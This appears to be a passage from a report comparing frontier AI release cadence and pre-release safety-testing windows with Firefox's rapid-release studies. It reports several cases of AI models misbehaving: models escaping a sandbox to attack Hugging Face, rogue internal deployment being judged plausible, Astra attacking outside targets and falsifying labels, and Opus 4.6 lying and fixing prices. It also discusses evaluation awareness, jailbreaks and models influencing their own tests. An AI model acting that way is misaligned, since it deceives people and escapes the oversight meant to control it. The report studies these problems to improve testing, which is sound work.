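A second count, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), is much more selective. It covers major releases from early 2023 to June 2026, and lists 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. Over the last four quarters, Anthropic had 6 releases (one every 61 days) and OpenAI had 5 (one every 73 days), intervals about twice as long as Segreto's for the first half of 2026. SwiftAlerts excludes "point releases" to avoid rewarding companies for inflating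 their version numbers, but it includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which look a lot like point releases, so other people applying the same rule could easily get different totals.

In both counts, Meta released no frontier language models after Llama 4 in April 2025, at least until the summer of 2026. Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026, whereas SwiftAlerts found that Google's pace was flat through 2025 and then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts describes DeepSeek's pace as steady and quarterly, but counts two releases in the latest year. Only Segreto's count includes xAI. The evidence for a sustained acceleration is therefore good for two companies and weak for the rest.

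SwiftAlerts counted releases to test a remark by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that companies would be expected to ship faster if AI is helping to build its own successors. The pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic is consistent with this, but SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often could also explain it. Segreto describes one such decision, in which companies stopped saving up improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them as they go. Companies can make that switch only once, which is a good reason to doubt his headline projection of a new frontier model every day by 2029.

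### Models that only staff can use

Public release dates also don't include the time a company uses a model internally before launch. By August 7, 2026, OpenAI had evaluated Astra and was requiring extra monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. OpenAI released Astra publicly on September 3, after running it internally for at least 27 days, and probably much longer.

AI developers keep some models for internal use. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models. One is broadly similar to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the other as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intends to keep it for internal use. The company says the improvement is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. This suggests a modest gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models that summer, though the comparison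 is the company's own.

A model can be dangerous before it is released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. As part of the same effort, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude might do this, according to Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report*.

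This leads to an objection to slowing public releases. Suppose a company's internal models improve continuously and it spends 30 days preparing each one for release. Just after a release, the public model is 30 days behind the internal one. If the next release comes *T* days later, the public model is 30 + *T* days behind by then, and the average lag over the interval is

average lag = 30 + T/2.

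The public model is on average about 55 days behind the company's internal model when releases come every 49 days, and 115 days behind when they come every 170 days. With the slower schedule, staff would spend longer using systems more advanced than any that outside researchers, customers and most officials had tried. Competitors would also know less about what the company could do.

The objection is strongest if a rule slows releases but not development. If training slows as well, a lag of 115 days might represent no more progress than 55 days did before. A wider gap may also be worthwhile when the new model is dangerous, because a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. That depends on how good the internal monitoring is, and METR's findings are a reason not to assume it is good.

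### Delays and pauses in 2026

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in 2026 mostly concerned training and internal use. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In its August 18 statement, OpenAI described several responses:

- Right after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored these uses case by case.
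- It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.
- It kept many Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. It didn't say when it would otherwise have launched Astra, so we can't tell how many days the public release was delayed.

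After two incidents in which its models misbehaved, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It announced the pause in the same week it launched Fable 5.1.

Neither company launched a new general-purpose model between July 24 and September 1. The pauses might have contributed to this 39-day gap, but Anthropic had gone longer without a release five times since August 2025, before it announced any pause. The two companies then released new models on nine days between September 1 and November 17. A company can keep releasing models it has already trained during a training pause, so any effect on public releases may take months to appear.

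Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants slowdowns to be predictable, verifiable by outsiders and applied to every frontier developer, and he wants companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

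## How long testers get before a release

A longer interval between releases leads to deeper testing only if testers get some of the extra time. The best public evidence on testing time is about outside testers, because they or the developer sometimes publish their access dates. The table below covers METR; the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI); Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

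The figures up to November 2025 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the Substack writer miclchen compiled from system cards and testers' reports, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some entries by hand. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column shows the number of days since the same developer's previous general-purpose release.

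| Model | Tester | Time the tester had | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Outside experts | Unstated; recruiting began about 7 months before launch | 104 |
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | METR | 6 days | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Feb 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work | 112 |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | 27 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 2 |
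| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | 113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | AISI | Less than a week | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | AISI | 8 days | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | SecureBio | No dates in its summary | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Apollo | 3 days | 56 |

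### Why this isn't a simple decline

The seven months listed for GPT-4 are counted from when OpenAI began recruiting experts. OpenAI didn't state how long any expert had with the model, so the figure can't be compared directly with the three days at the bottom of the table. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from less than a week to 8 days and then to 3 working days. The 2026 windows are short, but most involve different testers from the 2025 ones, so the table can't show how much time any one tester lost. Of the windows with dates, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

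An evaluator with eight days of access may also leave out some kinds of testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It ran its standard benchmarks, and three of its biologists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model (get around its safeguards), and said it was therefore unsure whether a highly motivated user could. Its access ended two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out. OpenAI may have needed that time to act on the results, but SecureBio couldn't use it for further testing.

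Selective disclosure makes any trend harder to read. miclchen notes that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, so the published windows may not be typical. This could bias the table in either direction, because testers who felt rushed have a reason to report their window as a limitation, and developers who gave generous access have a reason to mention it. The table also omits models that no outsider tested before release, which had a window of zero days.

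### What testers told the press

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from six months for GPT-4 to just days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources attributed the cut to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, and that the word "reckless" came from a current tester. METR had a longer window with o3, which is consistent with these reports because a developer can give different testers access at different times.

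The Financial Times's sources also criticised how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models. This means training them further on specialised data to see how dangerous they could become. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, instead of the version it released.

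OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Outsiders could check the claim about checkpoints if OpenAI let them rerun a few tests on the released model. The argument about automation is stronger for some kinds of test than for others.

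The testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 made a similar complaint about time. One of them, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. If he is right, testers also have a reason to keep quiet about short windows, so the problem is probably worse than the public record shows. Neither press account gives enough dates to compare with the table.

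### What testers lose when time is short

Testers can run existing tests quickly, but unexpected behaviour often requires a new one. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI built a test around recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, it did so in 2 of 500. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't tell how far this explained the attacks. AISI had these results by launch day, but it was still running follow-up experiments to interpret them when OpenAI published the system card.

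Short windows also make it harder to find the limit of what a model can do. Testers have to try different prompts and tools, which can change the results a lot. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, an experimental set-up more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. Long tasks also use up time. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a widely used web browser. Experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to attack the official version. Those 41 hours would take up more than half of a three-day window.

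If testers start early enough to have a useful amount of time, they may get a version that later changes. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and afterwards confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. With GPT-5.5, according to eido-askayo (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own description, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and said the final configuration blocked the serious jailbreaks that outside testers had found, but AISI could not verify this, so no outsider had checked the fix.

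Rare failures take many runs to find. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the test only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to detect the problem in that model. As models improve, testers need more runs to find the failures that remain.

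Testers can also establish less in a fixed window as safeguards improve. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, and finds that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the second. AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But if the jailbreak for the first model took an hour, the one for the second would take a full working week, and a team with three days would probably report that it had found nothing.

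### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, so Apollo had at most 12 days to test it before release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because such a model may behave differently outside tests. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much more, and that these would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo said that readers shouldn't count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

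Anthropic had other evidence, including AISI's, but evaluation awareness made that harder to interpret too. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5, even though it was better at recognising tests. When AISI showed each model two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 72% of the time. AISI found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that Opus 4.6 might behave differently given a real opportunity.

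A third group, Andon Labs, found worrying behaviour while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model tried to fix prices with competitors, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Anthropic noted that the instructions had pushed the model unusually hard towards maximising profit. Even so, a wider range of tests found behaviour that a longer run of the same alignment tests might have missed.

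A few more weeks might not have been enough for Apollo. Evaluation awareness was still a problem in September, when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The model expressed it in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo published its results this time, but said that the awareness and the limited window meant low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Testers could do some of the research on evaluation awareness outside the testing window, using models that are already public, but they would still need time with each new model to find out whether the methods worked on it.

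### Who signs off, and what the public sees

At Anthropic, specialist teams test a model for dangerous capabilities and write a report. A separate team reviews and criticises the report, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO decide what level of protection the model needs. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, at this last step, the CEO "decides whatever he wants". At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. At both companies, the people who make the final decision on safety also run the business, which has an interest in releasing the model.

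Pre-release safety evidence increasingly depends on judgement. Opus 4.6 had reached most of the score thresholds that Anthropic once used to rule out a model's ability to automate its research, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with powerful enough ones. Surveys are quick enough for a tight release schedule, but all the respondents worked for Anthropic.

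Anthropic also describes a more direct effect of time pressure. Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company didn't think this created a significant risk, because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. But it warned that, while development timelines stay compressed, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A misaligned model could then influence its own test results, and counting hours of testing wouldn't reveal this failure of oversight.

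The public usually learns about the tests from the system card, but some important material comes out after the release. Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports for its new frontier models to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether they had crossed a capability threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day, expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests six days later, and on September 22 corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured evaluation.

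Most of these corrections were small, and the developers made them openly, but readers may have turned to a newer model by the time a correction appears. Anthropic's last listed correction to the Opus 4.6 card came 17 days after it released Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on the day it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Those two models got an appendix to Astra's card, whereas Opus 4.6 has its own card of more than 200 pages. Sharing a card can make sense for related models, but readers then have to work out which of the original tests still apply. A card's length isn't a good measure of its depth. The Opus 4.6 card has about 68 pages on alignment, of which roughly four describe work by AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs. Most of the rest is the company's account of its own tests, and a developer can add plenty of that without giving outside testers more time.

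### Can developers test more in less time?

OpenAI's argument that automation speeds up testing has become more convincing since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. The testing included over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single chip about 80 years. OpenAI can run this work on many chips at once, so it can now do far more of this testing in a week than it used to.

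OpenAI also simulates deployment before release. It takes real conversations that users had with an older model, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and uses software to label policy violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI compared its predictions for GPT-5.5 with that model's real use, they were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Simulation is a quick way to catch changes in familiar problems, but it can't show how people will use a new ability, because the conversations come from people using the old model.

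Outside testers with their own idea of what counts as dangerous can find problems that remain after a developer's very large automated search. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of the biological requests SecureBio's experts considered high-risk, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI may draw the line in a different place, and its automated search was for jailbreaks, whereas SecureBio's test mostly measured which requests the system would refuse.

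Testing can also begin before a model is finished. In a post on X quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests, so external deployment is no longer the important barrier. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, and OpenAI gave red-teamers versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Early access gives testers time to prepare and may catch problems before staff start using the model. But Anthropic found that some snapshots were better at biology and others at cybersecurity or autonomous work, so it used the highest score from any snapshot as a precaution. Using the highest score works for measuring dangerous abilities, but the final model's behaviour still needs to be tested separately.

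Testers can reuse some of their work from one model to the next. AISI used its existing tests of whether models sabotage safety research on Astra, and SecureBio uses the same biology benchmarks on model after model. Reusing tests saves set-up time and makes models easier to compare, but it stops working once models get nearly everything right. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's main cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress. Replacing tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

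For some tests, the kind of access testers get matters more than how long they get it. Apollo managed its tens of thousands of Astra runs because, for two of its three days, it had high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning. It lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with GPT-5.5's instead. SecureBio had trouble measuring GPT-5.5's ability to design proteins because the model kept refusing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version trained not to refuse, so SecureBio could test abilities that refusals would have hidden in the safeguarded model.

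Testers still need time, even when computers repeat known tests faster and better access makes each day more productive, because experts have to notice something odd, think of an explanation and design an experiment to check it. AISI had good enough access to measure Astra's ability to control its written reasoning, but it couldn't complete its tests of whether Astra might evade monitoring during longer tasks. It said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

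### Do windows shrink when releases speed up?

The table shows no sign of a strong link between longer release intervals (last column) and longer testing windows, though twelve models and a handful of testers are too few to rule out a weak one. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, which came 113 days after OpenAI's previous release. But it did most of its work on Sonnet 3.7 in a week, even though Anthropic had gone 112 days without a release. METR had at least 15 days with o3, which OpenAI launched only two days after GPT-4.1. Of AISI's three windows with Anthropic, the shortest came after the longest interval.

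The evidence that testers get less time when several developers release at once is mixed. The two shortest testing windows coincided with rival launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. But in November 2025, when GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 all came out, METR had two weeks and AISI had eight days.

A long wait before launch doesn't guarantee outside testers much time. OpenAI ran Astra internally for weeks before releasing it, but Apollo's testing lasted three days. There may have been good reasons for some of the difference, such as tighter security and the need for a nearly finished version. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by another month, spent all of it on training, and still given Apollo three days.

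At the fastest pace, though, the interval between releases starts to matter. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. To give testers three weeks with GPT-6.1 Sol before its launch, the company would have had to hand it over two weeks before GPT-6 Sol came out. Testers would then have had to work on both models at once and decide, before the public had used either, which one needed more attention.

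## What happened when software projects released faster

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, faced the problem of overlapping tests in 2011 and built the overlap into its schedule. It had released a major version roughly once a year, but after Firefox 4 in March of that year it switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Mozilla's bug reports, crash reports and code history are public, so several research teams have compared Firefox before and after the switch.

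Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks, but each version took at least 18 weeks to make. New features spent six weeks on each of three test channels, called Nightly, Aurora and Beta, before they reached everyone. While the public used one version, Mozilla was developing or testing the next three. By one estimate, about 100,000 people used Nightly, 1 million used Aurora, 10 million used Beta and more than 100 million used the public version. Although the interval between major releases had fallen by almost 90%, outsiders still had about 12 weeks to try each version before its launch.

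### Bugs, crashes and fixes

Three studies cover most of what changed. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared crashes and crash-related bugs in Firefox 3.6 and 4 with those in Firefox 5 to 9. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's system tests, most of them manual, from 2006 to 2012. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) followed 72,114 issues, including bugs and new features, from report to release.

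| Measure | Long cycles | Six-week cycles | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time before a crash (median) | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | Khomh and colleagues |
| Time to fix a crash-related bug found after release (median) | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
| Time to fix any issue (median) | 9 days | 6 days | da Costa and colleagues |
| Wait between a fix and its release (median) | 54 days | 104 days | da Costa and colleagues |
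| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| People who ran tests (total) | 6,010 | 105 | Mäntylä and colleagues |

Firefox didn't become noticeably buggier. Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference in crashes per day, or in crash-related bugs reported per day after a release. But they had only five major versions from the new schedule, so they could have missed a moderate change. When the newer versions did crash, they crashed sooner after the user opened the browser. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that crashes started coming sooner around Firefox 4, which Mozilla had built on the old schedule, and that several other big projects were under way at the time. Faster releases are probably only part of the explanation.

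Mozilla fixed bugs faster after the switch, but it fixed a smaller share of them. Almost every version on the old schedule had at least half of its reported crash bugs fixed, but no version on the new schedule did. The engineers thought hard bugs were moving to later versions. The study's timing may also have contributed. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues reported the same fix times in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* in 2012, only months after the newest versions came out. A bug from one of those versions that needed a year of work would have counted as unfixed, and the median would have excluded its long fix time.

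Fixes also took longer to reach users once they were ready, so the total time from report to release barely changed. The new 104-day wait nearly matches the 105 days that Mozilla's schedule would produce. A fix that arrives at a random point in Nightly's six weeks waits three weeks there on average, then 12 more on Aurora and Beta. The benefit was that waiting times varied much less than before.

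On its old schedule, Mozilla sent out many fixes in minor releases between the major ones. Counting major and minor releases together, da Costa and colleagues found a median interval of 40 days before the switch and 42 after it. Firefox had therefore been slow to ship new features but fairly quick to ship fixes, so we can learn less about annual updates from the 2011 switch than we might expect from the dates of the major versions.

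Most users moved to new versions sooner. Outdated versions took seven to nine weeks to fall below half of all crash reports after the releases of Firefox 3.6, 4 and 5, but three to five weeks after Firefox 6, 7 and 8. Almost 20% of users, however, stayed on an outdated version for much longer. Many were companies that couldn't recheck their own systems every six weeks, so Mozilla created an Extended Support Release, which kept the same features for about a year and received security fixes.

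### How testing narrowed

Testers ran almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and 100 on Firefox 12. On the new schedule they ran more tests per day, but mostly repeated a small core of tests on each version. About 1,900 people tested Firefox 4. Firefox 10 had the most testers of any version on the new schedule, with 34, and it was an Extended Support Release that needed testing for much longer than usual. The typical load rose from about 35 test runs per tester per day to 120.

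The Mozilla test engineer whom Mäntylä and colleagues interviewed saw the narrower scope of testing as a strength, because it let his team focus on the features most likely to fail. But he said it had become harder to build a large community of testers. Mozilla often heard about problems only after a release, which in effect turned its early adopters into beta testers. To keep up, it nearly doubled its team of contract testers.

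These figures overstate the loss of testing. The count of 6,010 testers under the old schedule covers five years, while the count under the new one covers about a year. Mozilla had also automated its tests of translated versions and moved them out of the system that the researchers studied. The declines in testers and distinct tests remained after Mäntylä and colleagues controlled for release length and the project's development over time. The rise in daily test runs came from the shorter release intervals alone.

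AI testers also rely on standard tests when time is short, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. Repeating a core set of tests is a sensible way to catch old problems, but it makes testers less likely to find new ones.

### Attackers need time to learn new code

The Extended Support Release gave researchers an unusually good comparison, because Mozilla maintained a fast-changing and a slow-changing Firefox at the same time, from the same original code. *Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared the security flaws disclosed in each. The fast version gained about 290,000 lines of code every six weeks on average, and about 10% of its code changed in some way. Updates to the slow version added about 4,700 lines. If new code were especially easy to attack, the fast version should have had many more known flaws.

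The fast version had 465 flaws, and the slow version had 420. Nearly all the flaws in the slow version also affected the fast one, which means they were in the older code that both shared. Only 45 affected the fast version alone, and just five of those were in newly added code and became public while that version was current.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to the time attackers need to learn new code. To exploit it, attackers have to work out how it fits together, find a weakness and adapt their tools. With familiar code, they can reuse what they already know. If Mozilla changes the code again before they finish, some of their work is wasted, so each release gives the new code a short "honeymoon" without successful attacks.

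However, the data cover when people disclosed flaws, not how many existed. Mozilla removed an average of 160,000 lines per version while adding 290,000, so much of the new code stayed in the browser and attackers could study it for longer than six weeks. Firefox 19 introduced 35 of the flaws in the study, and about 70% of them became public only 12 weeks later, with Firefox 21. A honeymoon prevents harm only if the developer finds or removes the flaw before an attacker finds it. Even if attackers needed no time to learn the code, flaws that take a year to find by chance would rarely surface within six weeks of release.

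The length of the honeymoon also depends on who is attacking. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra needed less than two days to attack a web browser. Attackers with tools like it could learn new code well within a six-week cycle, although defenders could use the same tools to search the code before release.

An insider's blog post, *Rapid releases and security*, gives a simpler reason why Firefox's security held up. Developers felt less pressure to rush unfinished features in before a deadline because another release would follow in six weeks. Requests for in-depth security reviews also arrived more evenly, so reviewers no longer faced twenty in a single month. This steadier work is an advantage of a regular schedule even when attackers are fast.

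### Urgent patches

Some fixes can't wait 15 weeks, so Mozilla lets developers ask to move an urgent patch straight to a later channel. The patch misses six weeks of testing for each channel it skips. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) reports 7,267 such requests between September 2014 and August 2016, or about 70 a week. Most were for patches to fix crashes or features that didn't work properly, and 285 were to change the public version directly.

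Some of these patches caused new faults, and those that did tended to be larger. To limit the risk, Mozilla's rules said that a patch for Beta should already have worked on an earlier channel, and that testers should ideally have been able to reproduce the problem it fixed. Release managers, who were separate from the code reviewers, could reject a request. They took longer to decide on requests they rejected, and tended to trust patches from certain developers.

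With the urgent route, a developer can add features slowly and still repair a serious fault within a day, which answers the common objection that slower releases delay security fixes. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how the company once fixed a flaw from a hacking contest in less than 21 hours, far faster than its normal cycle. But a route that handles 70 requests a week is a second release process, and it needs its own tests and people with the authority to refuse requests.

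### What surveys of software teams show

Firefox is only one project. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues, 2021) studied 420 open-source projects with a median of 10 days between releases. It found no significant link between cycle length and how projects handled bugs, including how quickly they fixed them and what share they fixed. All these projects already released quickly, so the result is weak evidence about moving from yearly releases to monthly ones. It does suggest that a team that already releases quickly shouldn't expect better bug handling just from releasing faster.

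DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, runs a yearly survey of people across the industry. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, the programme's two main measures are throughput, which covers speed and efficiency, and instability, which covers the quality and reliability of releases. In the 2024 survey, teams in the fastest group released whenever they wanted and reported that about 5% of their changes failed. The slowest group released less than once a month and reported 40%. Of the two groups in between, the faster one reported more failures. Teams that released between once a day and once a week reported 20%, while those that released between once a week and once a month reported 10%.

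Even if stability rose steadily with release frequency, that wouldn't show that releasing faster makes software more stable. A team with good automated tests can release often and break little, so the tests may be responsible for both. Stability can also make releases faster, since a team that keeps repairing its last release has less time to prepare the next one. Product type matters as well, because a simple website is easier to update safely than a bank's payment system. Khomh and colleagues mention Escrow.com, a payments company that shortened its cycle to two weeks and had 70% fewer defects. But the company had also reorganised its teams and adopted several other new practices, so nobody can tell how much the shorter cycle contributed.

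Failure rates can be misleading too. If a team goes from making 100 changes a month, with 10% failing, to making 400 changes a month, with 5% failing, its failure rate halves but its failures double from 10 to 20. That may still be an improvement if the new failures are smaller and easier to repair. A failure rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The latest annual edition, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), found that speed and stability do not always improve together. It surveyed nearly 5,000 people, according to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Greater use of AI was associated with both higher throughput and greater instability. The previous year's edition had also linked AI use to instability, but to lower throughput. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed but the systems around them have not yet caught up.

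This result is also a correlation. DORA, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), says only that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI "will report" more instability. Teams with unstable software might also turn to AI for help. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI makes a similar point, that organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews amplify their problems when they adopt AI.

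Some companies are expanding their safeguards as they speed up. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls after AI increased the volume of code changes, and adjusted its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks.

### What makes speed tolerable

Mozilla depended on similar safeguards. Its computers ran thousands of automated tests each time a developer added code, and contributors could try a patch on a separate server before it affected anyone else's work. An engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the first few rapid releases were painful because Mozilla had put its automation together quickly and staff often had to step in. Mozilla also had nobody in charge of each release from start to finish until it created a team for this.

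Gradual release helped find faults that tests had missed. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000 each day. By the estimates above, it would produce about one report a day on Nightly, which is easy to dismiss, 10 on Aurora, 100 on Beta and 1,000 in the public version. *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024) describes a network fault that froze Firefox. It was already present in Nightly and Beta, but so few people ran into it that Mozilla overlooked it until the public release. Early users can also differ from everyone else. Nightly users, for example, tend to have more powerful computers.

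Mozilla also needed to notice faults and undo them. Every copy of Firefox could automatically report a crash, and Mozilla's servers grouped similar reports so that engineers could start with the most common crashes. If a new feature caused trouble on a test channel, Mozilla could switch it off and release everything else on time.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of new detection rules to Windows computers running its software, without staging the release. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had worked because they never checked the 21st. The new one did, which made the program read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the fault had already affected about 8.5 million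 computers. Many couldn't restart properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the program itself, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once, because customers needed quick protection against new attacks. That need justified releasing quickly, but it didn't justify skipping staging. The crashes were immediate, so sending the file to a small share of computers for an hour would probably have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for these files.

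### Which findings carry over to AI models

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. The CrowdStrike case applies quite directly to system-layer changes, which can look like minor settings but alter what every user gets within minutes. Developers should release these changes in stages and monitor them, as they would a new program. The lessons are harder to apply to changes in a model's weights.

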